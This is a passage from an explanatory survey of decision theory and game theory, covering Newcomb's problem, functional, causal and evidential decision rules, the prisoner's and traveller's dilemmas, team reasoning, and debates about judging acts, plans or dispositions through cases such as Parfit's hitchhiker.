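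MacAskill argues that there is often no fact about whether two things run the same function. A foreign calculator might put a minus sign in front of an answer wherever ours has none, and leave it out wherever ours has one. It computes a different function from ours if the minus sign means the same thing in both countries, but the same function if people there use the sign to mark positive numbers and omit it for negative ones. The machine's inner workings fit both descriptions. Fiona's choice in Newcomb's problem could then depend on how people interpret the predictor's symbols.

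*Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* defends functional decision theory by arguing that if the agent and the predictor both depend on the same decision procedure, taking one box must be right. But MacAskill points out that most predictors would not need to run anything like the agent's decision procedure. Perhaps Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both, and the predictor has only asked where the agent comes from. Or perhaps the predictor has painted the transparent box in the agent's favourite colour and expects the agent to take it. The theory counts these as mere correlations, so an agent who follows it should take both boxes. One can also imagine a series of predictors, from a simple physical process to a full simulation of the agent, each only slightly more sophisticated than the last. Somewhere in the series the agent must switch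 from taking both boxes to taking one, although the predictors before and after the switch are almost the same.

A defender of functional decision theory can accept that Fiona takes both boxes when the predictor knows only her nationality. Perhaps people who favour taking one box should ask how the predictor makes its prediction, but they usually don't, so MacAskill thinks this concession gives up the theory's main attraction.

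### How the predictor does it

Neal builds his analysis on that question. His first kind of predictor uses ordinary statistics. Suppose that 80% of people belong to a group in which 5% would take one box, and 20% to a group in which 55% would. If the predictor always goes with the majority of your group, she is right about 73% of those who take one box and 89% of those who take both. If she instead predicts "one box" for everybody in the second group and for a random 13.9% of the first, she is right about 77% of each. Eve's rule needed only 50.05%, so this is a real Newcomb problem that someone with enough money and few scruples could set up today. (The scruples matter because she would have to collect her figures by convincing volunteers that she could already predict them.)

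The two rules conflict only if nothing the participant knows about herself changes her confidence that the prediction matches her choice. This condition fails in a story Neal discusses, in which the predictor asks a philosophy student only whether she studies philosophy. The student knows that nearly all her classmates take both boxes, so she can work out that the opaque box is empty before she chooses. Her choice then gives her no further evidence about the box, and even Eve would take both. Neal shows by calculation that the condition can hold, for example when people have no idea what distinguishes their group from the others.

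For such predictors Neal recommends taking both boxes, and he argues for this with a simpler problem. The predictor makes a single prediction for all adults in Toronto. She fills everybody's opaque box if most of them would take one box, and nobody's if most would take both. Participants know that the majority is 80% but not which choice it favours. If Eve sees herself as a typical Torontonian, she will think the opaque boxes are 80% likely to be full if she takes one box and 20% likely if she takes both. The expected value is then $800,000 for one box and $201,000 for both, so she takes one. Yet the opaque boxes are either all full or all empty, and people who take both always leave with $1,000 more than those who take one, so the usual argument that one-boxers end up richer fails here.

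Neal then argues that the standard problem has the same structure. Some mixture of genes, schooling and reading has influenced both your choice and the choices in the predictor's records. If you knew exactly which influences were at work, you would take both boxes, whatever those influences were, so you should take both without knowing. Ahmed had already replied to an argument of this kind. Your act is evidence of what is in the box before you learn the cause, but not afterwards, so Eve faces two different problems and can consistently answer them differently. Neal's examples don't refute that reply, but they make Carl's choice look more natural and show that the problem can't be dismissed as too fantastic to have an answer.

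His second kind of predictor is nearly always right, say 99.99% of the time, and he thinks that this would require a detailed simulation of the participant's thoughts. If such a simulation is conscious, you can't tell whether you are the person or the simulation. Suppose you give each a probability of one half. If you are the person, taking one box loses you $1,000. If you are the simulation, it causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in the real box. The expected gain from taking one box is

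0.5 × (−1,000) + 0.5 × 1,000,000 = 499,500

so Carl takes one box too, without any change to his rule. This depends on a theory of consciousness on which a good enough simulation has experiences, and on the simulation's caring what happens to the real person. If it doesn't care, Carl should choose as though he were the person and take both.

Neal's calculation settles his own case, but the same move does not rescue the causal rule in every problem with a predictor where Fiona seems to do better. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) examines whether a causal reasoner can always follow the policy that was best in advance by using some theory of how likely you are to be each copy of yourself. Its positive results require the world to respond continuously to the agent's policy. Without that condition, there is a problem in which no acceptable theory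 works. An acceptable theory must take seriously the possibility of being any exact copy that might exist, and must give no weight to situations that have no chance of arising.

In Newcomb's problem, Neal's version of Carl and MacAskill's reading of Fiona make the same choice. Both take two boxes if the predictor relies on statistics and one box if the predictor runs a simulation. Eve takes one box in either case.

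In *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, Sjölander (2026) asks which decision theory a policy-maker should spread, perhaps through schools, to give people the highest average utility. He writes each problem as a set of equations that state what causes what, and includes the agent's decision theory as one of the variables. If people's beliefs are correct and the theory affects them only through what they do, the causal rule does at least as well as the evidential one. The smoking lesion problem meets these conditions.

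Newcomb's problem is different because the theory people are taught may also affect the prediction. Suppose that teaching everyone Carl's rule instead of Eve's raises the probability that the predictor expects "both" by Δ. Carl's rule gains each person $1,000 from the second box but loses them Δ × $1,000,000 on average, so it is better only if Δ is below 0.001. If the predictor uses only age and education, the lessons don't affect her predictions, so Δ is 0 and Carl's rule is better by $1,000. If she reads faces or brain activity and Δ is 0.5, Eve's rule is better by $499,000. The accuracy of past predictions doesn't settle which rule to teach, because the predictor may have relied on something that the lessons would leave unchanged.

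Sjölander also finds an ambiguity in the causal rule. Suppose that 60% of people do well only if they smoke and 40% do well only if they don't. If "what the act would bring about" means its average effect in the population, everybody smokes and 60% do well. If it means the effect on the particular person, and people know which kind they are, everybody does well. He calls the second rule personal decision theory and suspects that some writers on the causal rule, and perhaps on the evidential one, had it in mind, although he found no clear statement of this in the literature. Personal decision theory also leads to taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

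His results assume that agents have correct beliefs about the quantities their rule uses and, for Newcomb's problem, that the predictor treats any two theories alike if they lead to the same act. They also concern which rule a policy-maker should promote, not which act Carl should choose. Carl could accept the results, vote for schools that teach Eve's rule, and still take both boxes, because the predictor had already filled them before he arrived.

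## When outcomes depend on other maximisers

In game theory, every player has a utility function, unlike the predictor in Newcomb's problem, who has nothing to gain or lose. Each player's result depends on what all of them choose. Telling a player to maximise expected utility is therefore incomplete, because her expected utility depends on how likely the others are to make each choice, and they are trying to work out the same about her.

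A best response is an act that gives a player the highest expected utility, given what the others do or, if she is unsure, her beliefs about what they will do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015) quotes the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, who held that games need no special concept of rationality beyond this. On his view, other people's acts are facts about an uncertain world, like natural disasters, and a player needs only beliefs about them. How many acts this definition rules out as irrational depends on which beliefs it allows.

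### From rationality to common belief in it

Gita picks a row and Hugo picks a column, at the same time and without talking. The first number in each cell is Gita's utility and the second is Hugo's.

| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 3, 3 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Middle | 1, 1 | 3, 3 | 1, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, 4 | 0, 0 | 4, 0 |

If all we know is that both are rational, we can exclude only Right. Left gives Hugo more than Right in every row, so no belief about Gita makes Right a best response. Gita might still choose Bottom. Suppose she thinks Hugo will choose Right with probability q, and is otherwise equally likely to choose Left or Centre. Top is then worth 2 − 2q to her, Middle 2 − q and Bottom 4q, so Bottom is best if q is above 0.4.

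If Gita also believes that Hugo is rational, q is 0 and Bottom is worth nothing, so we can exclude it too. In a larger game we might continue, using what Hugo believes about Gita's beliefs, and so on. Here the process stops, because Top and Left are best responses to each other, and so are Middle and Centre.

Players have common belief in rationality if everyone believes that everyone is rational, everyone believes that everyone believes this, and so on without end. In 1984 Douglas Bernheim and David Pearce independently worked out which acts are compatible with it, and called them rationalisable. Gita can rationalise Top by expecting Left, which she thinks Hugo will choose because he expects Top, and so on. Hugo can rationalise Centre by expecting Middle. Neither breaks any rule by acting on these beliefs, but they get 1 each, when either could have had 3 by switching.

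Sugden asks how Gita could arrive at a probability for Left. Someone who forecasts rain in Norwich ten days ahead can use climate records and a theory of the weather. Gita has to predict a man whose choice depends on his prediction of her, so her reasoning has no end point. Sugden concludes that common knowledge of rationality is an incoherent assumption in some games, because it requires players to have probabilities they cannot form. This conclusion seems too strong if players can form beliefs in other ways. Gita may have noticed, for example, that people tend to pick the first item on a list. But then her beliefs rest on evidence about people that she can't get from assuming they are rational.

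### What Nash equilibrium adds

A Nash equilibrium is a combination of acts in which each player's act is a best response to what the others actually do. Top with Left and Middle with Centre are both Nash equilibria, but Top with Centre is not.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, common knowledge of rationality is neither necessary nor sufficient for players to reach an equilibrium, though people often suppose that it explains why they do. Aumann and Brandenburger (1995) begin *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium* by observing that if each player is rational, knows her own utilities and knows what the others will choose, their choices form an equilibrium, even if no player knows that the others are rational.

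Their main results cover players who don't know each other's acts but assign probabilities to them. With two players, these probabilities form an equilibrium if each player knows both players' utilities, that the other is rational, and what probabilities the other assigns. Suppose Gita is certain that Hugo will play Left, while Hugo is certain that she will play Middle. If Gita knew what Hugo believed and that he was rational, she would expect him to play Centre, so she could not be certain of Left.

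One more pair of beliefs passes this test: Gita thinks Left and Centre are equally likely, and Hugo thinks Top and Middle are. Theorists have traditionally described this as an equilibrium in which both players toss coins. But Top and Middle are each worth 2 to Gita, so she has no reason to toss a coin. Aumann and Brandenburger take the probabilities to describe Hugo's uncertainty about a definite choice that Gita has made. John Nash proved that every finite game has at least one equilibrium if such probabilities are allowed, though computing one may be hard.

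The conditions are stricter with three or more players. The probabilities must be common knowledge, and the players must have a common prior, which means their probabilities differ only because they have different information. Sugden sees no reason why rational people should have a common prior, since the same evidence may support more than one set of beliefs.

Even the conditions for two players are hard for strangers to meet when they choose simultaneously. They are easier to meet when a custom guides the choice, such as driving on a particular side of the road. A definition on which rational players always reach an equilibrium therefore requires them to have accurate beliefs about each other, but people can maximise expected utility without such beliefs.

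### The prisoner's dilemma

In some games a player's beliefs about the others make no difference. Two suspects in separate cells can each keep quiet, which counts as cooperating with the other, or incriminate the other, which counts as defecting. With the usual numbers, their utilities are:

| | Hugo cooperates | Hugo defects |
|---|---|---|
| Gita cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Gita defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

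By defecting, Gita gains 2 if Hugo cooperates and 1 if he defects. Hugo's position is the same, so both defect and get 1 when they could have had 3. Gold and Sugden (2007), in *Theories of Team Agency*, report that when people play such games once, anonymously and for money, 40 to 50 per cent typically cooperate. (David Gauthier argued that it can be rational to be disposed to cooperate with people who share the disposition, which raises the question of whether to judge acts or dispositions.)

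Perhaps the people who cooperate care about each other. Suppose each player weights the other's payoff by w and their own by 1 − w. Against a cooperator, cooperating is still worth 3 and defecting is worth 5(1 − w), so cooperating is better if w > 0.4. Against a defector, cooperating is worth 5w and defecting is worth 1, so cooperating is better if w > 0.2. If w is 0.3, each does best by doing the opposite of the other, and if w is 0.5, both should cooperate whatever they expect the other to do.

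But people with these weights are no longer in a prisoner's dilemma. *Cooperation fairness and team reasoning* notes that game theorists commonly take utilities to include everything that motivates the players. If Gita's utilities of 5, 3, 1 and 0 already include her concern for Hugo, she should still defect. The players don't have to be selfish to face these numbers. Two aid workers, each devoted to a different village, could face them in lives saved.

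### Playing against a near-copy

The argument for defecting assumes that Gita's choice is no evidence of Hugo's. If she thinks he will probably do whatever she does, the evidential and causal rules can give different best responses.

Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, argues that the two puzzles are the same. In his version of the dilemma, each prisoner may take $1,000, and each receives $1,000,000 if the other prisoner leaves the $1,000 alone. He gets there from Newcomb's problem by removing what he considers inessential:

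1. In Newcomb's problem, you get the million only if someone predicts that you will leave the thousand. You cannot affect the prediction.
2. The prediction need not come first. It could happen while you choose, or afterwards, as long as you still can't affect it.
3. Nobody has to make a forecast. It is enough if your million depends on some process whose result could support one.
4. One such process is to put a copy of you in the same situation and see what the copy does.
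5. The other prisoner is already in the same situation, and may be enough like you to serve as a rough copy.

With these sums, even a very rough copy of you is enough, because the evidential rule favours leaving the thousand if you think the two of you are more than 50.05% likely to choose alike. The threshold is the same for Newcomb's predictor. With the usual numbers, the resemblance must be closer. If r is the chance that Hugo does the same as Gita, cooperating is worth 3r and defecting is worth r + 5(1 − r) = 5 − 4r, so cooperating is better only if r is above 5/7, or about 71%.

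Eve, who follows the evidential rule, would therefore cooperate with someone 90% likely to match her, while Carl, who follows the causal rule, would defect even against an exact duplicate. Fiona would cooperate with a duplicate because the same function produces both their choices. Lewis accepts Carl's dominance argument, and calls taking the thousand "ratting" because he thinks doing so is rational.

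Lewis also wanted to answer people who dismissed Newcomb's problem as too fanciful to matter. He argued that it has the same structure as the prisoner's dilemma, which is common. His argument is convincing, but it does not show that Eve and Carl often disagree in practice. Suppose Hugo is a stranger, and Gita thinks he has a 45% chance of cooperating whatever she does. Cooperating is then worth 0.45 × 3 = 1.35 and defecting 0.45 × 5 + 0.55 × 1 = 2.8, so even Eve would defect. Lewis accepts that both rules recommend defecting if the players are too unlike each other.

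### The traveller's dilemma

The economist Kaushik Basu devised a game in 1994 to challenge the standard view of rational play. As Scientific American's *The Traveler's Dilemma* describes it, an airline has damaged identical antiques belonging to two travellers. Each writes down a whole number of dollars from 2 to 100. If the numbers match, both travellers receive that amount. Otherwise, the traveller who wrote the lower number receives that amount plus $2, and the other receives the lower number minus $2.

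If Gita and Hugo both write 100, they get $100 each. But Gita would get $101 by writing 99 instead. If Hugo also writes 99, she does better with 98, and so on down to 2, which is the only equilibrium. We can also reach 2 without assuming an equilibrium. If Gita thinks Hugo might write 99 or 100, then 99 is better for her than 100. If she is sure he will write less, some lower number is better for her than 100. So 100 is never a best response. Once both players know this, the same reasoning excludes 99, then 98, and so on, until only 2 is left after 98 rounds.

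The result depends heavily on those 98 layers of belief. If Gita thinks Hugo is equally likely to write any number from 95 to 100, her best responses are 96 and 97, each of which earns her about $96.83 on average. Writing 2 would earn her $4.

Most experiments have contradicted the equilibrium prediction. Monica Capra and colleagues had students choose any amount from 80 to 200 cents. The average choice was 180 when the bonus and penalty were 5 cents and 120 when they were 80 cents, although the equilibrium is 80 in both cases. As students repeated the game, their choices fell towards 80 if the bonus was large but rose towards 200 if it was small. Ariel Rubinstein ran an online version without payment, in which about 2,500 people chose any amount from $180 to $300. Fewer than one in seven chose $180, and 55% chose $300.

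Expertise doesn't seem to change this much. Becker, Carter and Naeve (2005), in *Experts Playing the Traveler's Dilemma*, invited members of the Game Theory Society to play and found that very few both expected the equilibrium and played it. Of the 45 who chose a single number, 3 chose 2, 10 chose 100 and 23 chose a number from 95 to 99. The player drawn at random for payment had averaged $85 a game.

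Most of these experts were still maximising. Writing 2 against them would have earned an average of about $4 a game, so a number in the nineties was a good response to what the others did. They did not expect everyone to follow the argument to its end. Writing 100 is harder to defend, since no belief about the other player's number makes it the best way to earn money. Basu suggests that many people don't want to let a fellow traveller down for the sake of one dollar.

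*Experiments with the Traveler's Dilemma* tried to separate explanations by changing each player's bonus and penalty independently. Changing only a player's own bonus and penalty affected his claims as much as changing both players'. Raising only the other player's lowered his claims if his own were low, but not otherwise. People therefore seem to respond mainly to what they stand to gain or lose, and less to how the other player's incentives might affect that player's choice.

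In Basu's hardest case, two clever, ruthless players care only about money and know this about each other. He expects that they would still write large numbers, and thinks there is something rational about rejecting the argument for 2, though he admits that this is hard to formalise. But if Gita were certain at all 98 layers, she would be certain that Hugo was going to write 2. Writing 97 would then earn her nothing, so it would make sense for her to write 2. It is hard to believe, though, that anyone could be so certain.

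### Hi-Lo and reasoning as a team

Nobody can gain by undercutting in the game called Hi-Lo, where the players want exactly the same thing:

| | Hugo plays High | Hugo plays Low |
|---|---|---|
| Gita plays High | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Gita plays Low | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

If p is the probability that Hugo plays High, Gita's expected utility is 2p from High and 1 − p from Low, so High is better for her only if p is above 1/3. The same is true for Hugo. Both playing Low is therefore an equilibrium, as is both playing High, and common knowledge of rationality does not rule out either. Yet almost everyone plays High, and it seems obvious that they should.

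Gold and Colman (2018), in *Team Reasoning and the Rational Choice of Payoff-Dominant Outcomes in Games*, review several attempts to show why rational players should choose High. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten added a principle that rational players choose the equilibrium that is best for everyone, but Harsanyi later abandoned it. Another argument is that Gita, knowing nothing about Hugo's choice, should assume he is equally likely to play High or Low, which makes High worth 1 to her and Low worth 0.5. But Hugo could work this out and would then play High for certain, so her assumption would be wrong. Altruism doesn't help either, because both players get the same payoff in every cell, and any weighted average of the two is that same payoff.

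The argument from equal chances is still sensible for ordinary people who are unsure how others think. Gold and Sugden grant that most plausible theories of imperfect rationality predict High, but they find it unsatisfactory that a theory should need imperfect players to explain success in such a simple game.

The economist Michael Bacharach, Sugden and the philosopher Natalie Gold have developed an alternative, in which a player asks "What should we do?" instead of "What should I do?" Gold and Sugden set out the reasoning of someone in a group as follows:

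1. I am a member of this group.
2. It is common knowledge among us that each of us identifies with the group, in the sense of thinking of it as a single agent with a single objective.
3. It is common knowledge that each of us wants to maximise the group's utility, U.
4. It is common knowledge that one combination of acts gives a higher U than any other.
5. So I should do my part in that combination.

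In Hi-Lo the best combination is for both to play High. Gita doesn't need to predict Hugo's choice first, because she is choosing among combinations. If the group has only one member, these steps reduce to ordinary individual maximising. Sugden compares a book about bridge with a book about chess. The bridge writer can advise both partners at once and assume that each will rely on the other to follow the advice.

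This reopens the question of whose utility counts, because someone has to define U. In Hi-Lo, U can be the payoff the players share. In the prisoner's dilemma, Gold and Colman use the sum of the two players' payoffs as the simplest choice. Mutual cooperation then scores 6, one-sided cooperation 5 and mutual defection 2, so team reasoners cooperate. Using the lower of the two payoffs gives 3, 0 and 1, so they still cooperate. But if the reward for defecting against a cooperator were 7 instead of 5, the sum would be highest when one player exploited the other, while the lower payoff would still be highest under mutual cooperation. The sum would also be the same whichever player did the exploiting, so the fourth step would fail.

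Adding payoffs also requires a common scale, as it did for Ann and her husband. If Gita's utilities were ten times as large, the sum would be highest when she exploited Hugo. Multiplying the payoffs avoids this problem, but the result then depends on each player's zero point, which is just as arbitrary.

Bacharach extended the theory to groups whose members can't be sure that the others are reasoning as a team. Suppose that each player in the original dilemma reasons as a team member with probability t and otherwise defects. If U is the sum, it is better for the team reasoners to cooperate whenever t is above zero. If U is the lower payoff, their cooperation has an expected value of 3t² + (1 − t)², compared with 1 if everyone defects, so it is better only if t is above one half. A definition based on team reasoning therefore needs a rule for unreliable partners as well as a formula for U.

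The main objection to the theory is that it does not specify when to reason as a team. Bacharach treated this as a matter of psychology, since a player may or may not happen to see the problem as one for "us". Gold and Colman think that it is probably impossible to prove that identifying with a group is rational, and that a moral argument is more promising. A proof would be difficult because each way of reasoning is best by its own standard. In the prisoner's dilemma, reasoning as an individual and defecting is best for Gita, given what Hugo will do, while reasoning as a team is best for the pair. Choosing either standard already assumes an answer to whether she should identify with the pair.

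The result also depends on who is in the team. Two shops that could undercut each other may be in a prisoner's dilemma, and if they reason as a team they will keep their prices high. If the team includes their customers, the best combination of actions for the team may be for both shops to cut prices.

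## Judging acts, plans or dispositions

In Hi-Lo, a team reasoner ranks combinations of acts instead of her own acts. Someone who acts alone also has to settle what to rank. She can look for the best act available now, the best plan for a series of acts, or the best disposition to have. (Computer scientists also rank whole programs, because computation is costly, but that is a later subject.)

In Parfit's hitchhiker case, from *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the best act differs from the best disposition. Suppose Iris's car breaks down in the desert. She has no cash on her, so she offers the only passing driver $100 when they reach her home. Rescue is worth 1,000,000 units of utility to her, and each dollar is worth 1. She cares about nothing else, not even keeping her promises, and nobody will punish her for breaking one. But the driver can tell whether she will pay.

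Once she is home, paying leaves Iris with 999,900 and refusing leaves her with 1,000,000, so the best act is to refuse. But if the driver is never wrong, people who would refuse stay in the desert and get nothing.

The driver doesn't have to be that good. Greene (2013), in *Rationality and Success*, works with a 90% chance of rescue for people who would pay and a 10% chance for people who would not. Iris's figures are then:

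| | Pay | Refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Act, once she is home | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |
| Disposition, before the driver decides | 0.9 × 999,900 = 899,910 | 0.1 × 1,000,000 = 100,000 |

If the driver is equally good at spotting both kinds of people, being disposed to pay is better as long as he is right more than 50.0025% of the time.

Carl, who follows the causal rule, and Eve, who follows the evidential rule, would refuse to pay, while Fiona, who follows the functional rule, would pay. The three divide the same way in Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes.

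Parfit made his hitchhiker a hopeless liar, so that the driver could detect what he believed. In similar stories by other philosophers, people detect dispositions or intentions. Greene argues that beliefs, dispositions and intentions matter only as clues to what the person will do, since any of them could change before it is time to pay. He also thinks the problem is common. For example, a man who can't face his usual four laps of the park might promise himself to stop after three. If he foresees that he will want to run the fourth after the third, the promise doesn't work and he stays at home.

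### Constrained maximisation

David Gauthier argued in *Morals by Agreement* (1986) that we should judge dispositions first. A disposition is rational if someone who has it can expect to do at least as well as they would with any other. An act is rational if it expresses a rational disposition, so on this view Iris should pay.

Gauthier applied his theory mainly to the prisoner's dilemma. A straightforward maximiser always picks the best act, and so defects. A constrained maximiser cooperates with people she expects to cooperate too, and defects against the rest. Constrained maximisation is a good disposition only if people can tell well enough who is disposed to cooperate.

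Take the payoffs that Gita and Hugo faced: 3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 5 and 0 when one exploits the other. Suppose two constrained maximisers recognise each other with probability p, and otherwise both defect. A straightforward maximiser passes for a constrained one with probability q, and then exploits the other player. If a share s of the population is constrained, the average payoffs are:

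Constrained: s × (1 + 2p) + (1 − s) × (1 − q)

Straightforward: s × (1 + 4q) + (1 − s)

Constrained maximisers do better if

p/q > 2 + (1 − s)/(2s)

When half the population is constrained, constrained maximisers do better than straightforward ones only if p is more than 2.5 times q. If p is 0.8 and q is 0.2, constrained maximisers average 1.7 and straightforward ones 1.4. If p is 0.6 and q is 0.4, constrained maximisers average 1.4 and straightforward ones 1.8. When only a tenth of the population is constrained, p must be more than 6.5 times q, so the first few constrained maximisers would have to be excellent judges of character. Gauthier thought people were "translucent", meaning that others can judge their dispositions better than by guessing, though not with certainty.

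MacIntosh (1991), in *Preference's Progress*, objects that the argument for acquiring the disposition is also an argument for dropping it later. Suppose Hugo has read Gita's disposition and has already cooperated. Her disposition can no longer affect his choice, so the best one for her to have from now on is a disposition to defect. If she can change, she should, and Hugo could have foreseen that. If she can't, something in her forces her to cooperate, which doesn't make cooperating rational. Gauthier could answer that the disposition that counts is the best one overall. But which one that is depends on whether we ask before or after Hugo has chosen, so the definition has to specify when dispositions are compared.

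Gauthier later withdrew part of the theory. In a 1994 article he held that it is rational to carry out an intention only if doing so leaves you better off than if you had never formed it. Iris still pays, because 999,900 is better than being left in the desert. Threats usually fail this condition. Suppose a country faces a 90% chance of an attack in which it would lose 100. A sincere threat to retaliate would reduce the chance to 5%, but the country would lose another 50 if it retaliated. Its expected loss is 0.05 × 150 = 7.5 if it makes the threat and 90 if it doesn't. On Gauthier's first theory, the country should make the threat and carry it out if it fails. On his second theory it should do neither, because retaliating would leave it worse off than if it had never made the threat.

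In *Assuring, Threatening, a Fully Maximizing Theory of Practical Rationality*, MacIntosh (2013) finds the second theory odd because it exposes people to a likely disaster to save them from an unlikely one. He adds that its recommendations conflict. If the country's leader could be brainwashed into wanting revenge, arranging this would be beneficial and therefore rational, but it would produce an intention that the theory forbids.

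### Sticking to a plan

Edward McClennen sets the date at which a plan is judged by tying the standard to a decision the person really made. His resolute chooser adopts the best plan and then follows it, even if another act would look better to someone with no earlier plan. Iris resolves at the roadside to pay, and when she gets home she pays because that was the best plan when she made it.

Verbeek, in *Justifying Rational Choice*, compares resolute choice with two other ways of planning. In one case, a man (call him Jonas) can take lottery ticket B now, or wait and then choose between tickets A and C. Each ticket's prize depends on which of three events happens, and he has no idea how likely each event is. He wants to minimise his largest possible regret, where regret is the difference between what he wins and the most he could have won with any ticket on offer.

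| Ticket | Event 1 | Event 2 | Event 3 | Largest regret, all three on offer | Largest regret, only A and C on offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $5 | $2 | $10 | 8 | 8 |
| B | $10 | $5 | $1 | 9 | |
| C | $0 | $10 | $4 | 10 | 6 |

Of the three tickets, Jonas likes A best, but once B is gone he prefers C to A. If he is myopic, he waits, planning to take A, but then takes C, which he originally liked least. If he is sophisticated, he foresees this and takes B now. If he is resolute, he waits and takes A.

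Each way of planning breaks a condition that sounds reasonable. The myopic Jonas doesn't follow his plan through. The sophisticated Jonas gets a different ticket than he would if he chose once among all three. The resolute Jonas doesn't treat the choice between A and C as a new decision.

Verbeek thinks Jonas should be resolute, because someone who cares about regret should go on counting the ticket he turned down. But if someone plans to try an addictive drug once and then stop, Verbeek would advise them to be sophisticated and not try it, because the plan will probably fail. A boy who finds girls disgusting should not try to make sure that he never comes to like them by enrolling in an all-male military school. These verdicts seem right, but they depend on how much willpower people have and which of their preferences deserve respect, and a ranking of the outcomes doesn't include that information.

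Resolute choice also requires advance warning. Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, points out that people in Newcomb's problem usually hear about the predictor only when they are offered the boxes. A resolute chooser who has made no earlier resolution then takes both. Christopher Meacham's version therefore uses hypothetical commitments, so that you follow the strategy you would have bound yourself to given your initial beliefs, before you had any evidence. Greene doubts that this rule is definite enough. If the prediction takes place at noon on 1 July 2017, binding yourself to take one box is worthwhile only before then, and it is hard to say how likely someone with no evidence should think it is that the prediction is still to come.

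### Changing what one wants

MacIntosh keeps the ordinary rule for acts but changes Iris's preferences. In *Preference's Progress* he counts a choice as rational if it best satisfies rational preferences. A set of preferences is rational if the agent could not satisfy it better by having a different set. Iris's preferences fail this test because she wants only rescue and money, and she would get more of what she wants if she also cared about keeping her word.

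By her present standards, then, she should come to care about keeping her word. Suppose she does, and would now lose 300 by breaking it. Once home, she pays, because she would rather lose 100 than 300. The problem of reverting also goes away, because she would judge any change by her new preferences, which include keeping her word and so count against changing back.

MacIntosh had earlier suggested this as the best way to read Gauthier. He argued in *Two Gauthiers?* (1989) that a disposition to cooperate is either a mechanism that makes people cooperate against their preferences or a new preference for cooperating. If it is a mechanism, they don't cooperate voluntarily, and if it is a preference, they aren't constraining themselves, because they are doing what they most want.

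The new preference has to be quite specific. Suppose Gita and Hugo merely come to like mutual cooperation best, with utilities of 40 for that, 30 for exploiting the other, 20 for mutual defection and 10 for being exploited. If each thinks the other has an even chance of cooperating, cooperating and defecting both have an expected utility of 25, so neither player has a reason to cooperate. MacIntosh therefore gives them a preference for cooperating with people who share that very preference, and for defecting against people who will probably defect or who would cooperate with anybody.

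His proposal works only for people who can change what they want in time, and Iris may not manage it while the driver waits. It also makes "her utility" ambiguous, because paying is the best act by her new preferences but wastes $100 by her old ones.

### Rational irrationality

Parfit accepted that Iris would be better off with a different disposition but denied that this makes it rational to pay. On his view, it can be rational to make oneself disposed to act irrationally. In his example, a robber threatens to kill a man's children one by one unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him irrational for a while, so that threats no longer influence him. Taking the drug is the best thing he can do, but what he does under its influence is still irrational. Likewise, if a pill would make Iris pay, she should take it at the roadside, but paying would still be irrational.

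This reply is consistent. It also gives Gauthier an answer to the case of the brainwashed leader, since he can approve of arranging the brainwashing without approving of the intention it produces. But it implies that Iris, if she is perfectly rational and has no pill, will probably die in the desert.

Some philosophers say that people like Iris are harmed by their inability to bind themselves, not by their rationality. Greene replies that Iris would also get home if she could charm any driver into helping, yet nobody would say that she is being punished for a lack of charm. Similarly, the driver leaves her behind because he expects her not to pay, not to punish her for being rational. If Carl knew that he would feel terrible about cheating the driver, he would pay, on purely causal grounds, and the driver would rescue him.

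Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle rewards an intention instead of a predicted act. A billionaire will give you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow that will make you ill for a day. You don't have to drink it to keep the money. Verbeek thinks only a resolute chooser can get the money. Greene thinks a straightforward maximiser does as well as anybody, since she would give herself the intention if she could and drop it after midnight. Verbeek seems right if people can't intend to do what they know they will have no reason to do.

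### "Why ain'cha rich?"

Perhaps we can settle whether to judge acts or something else by looking at results. In Newcomb's problem, people who take one box often ask people who take both: "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" Gallow's *Riches and Rationality* presents this argument as a conversation between two contestants who reason like Eve and Carl. If the predictor is right 90% of the time, Eve, who takes one box, averages $900,000 a game, while Carl, who takes both, averages $101,000.

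Carl answers, as David Lewis and James Joyce did, that the comparison is unfair because Eve had more money in front of her. He also reminds her of an earlier game in which both boxes were transparent. Carl and Eve saw an empty box and left with $1,000. Another contestant, Fred, saw a million dollars and took it, leaving the $1,000 behind. Eve thinks Fred chose badly. Carl says that if riches are evidence of rationality, she should admire Fred. She replies that Fred had different evidence and so faced a different choice. Her answer is fair, but by giving it she concedes that a comparison of riches has to meet conditions, and Carl can then propose his own.

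Greene thinks Eve's riches don't vindicate her theory because her success doesn't generalise. When the boxes are transparent, she ends up as poor as Carl, and the driver would leave them both in the desert for the same reason. Greene wants a "success-first" theory, one whose followers do well in all these cases. He starts from the idea that among people with the same goals, beliefs, abilities and luck, the most rational should tend to do best.

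Greene compares testing a decision theory to testing a medicine, where a pharmacist varies the treatment and keeps everything else the same. In Newcomb's problem, we could vary the act and hold fixed whatever the act doesn't cause, including the prediction. People who take both boxes then always get $1,000 more. Or we could vary the decision theory and start the experiment when people adopt it, before the prediction. People whose theory recommends one box then tend to get the million. On his account, someone who cares about causes can support either choice, depending on which experiment she thinks is right.

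A fair experiment must also give participants accurate beliefs and unlimited power to reason, and their rewards must depend on their theory only through the choices it leads them to make. If a demon killed everyone who believed in causal decision theory, that would therefore not be evidence against the theory. In the smoking lesion problem, neither smoking nor adopting a theory affects who gets the lesion, so Greene's approach recommends smoking.

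Greene finds none of the theories of Gauthier, McClennen and Meacham entirely satisfactory by this standard. But his standard doesn't always favour agents who end up richer. If the prediction was made before the agent was born, her decision theory can't have influenced it, and Greene says that comparing riches would then test whatever produced the agent, not her rationality. Yet people who take one box would still end up richer, and they could ask him the question Eve asks Carl.

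### Wealth held and wealth created

In Gallow's dialogue, Carl tries to make the comparison fair by giving both players the same opportunities, asking how much Eve would have made if her opaque box had been full only as often as his. This works for the boxes but not for a game with two doors. In that game, a predictor puts $100 behind the white door if it expects you to choose black, and behind the black door if it expects you to choose white, and it is right 80% of the time. Whichever door you choose, you average $20 when the other would have averaged $80, so both choices are irrational by Carl's standard.

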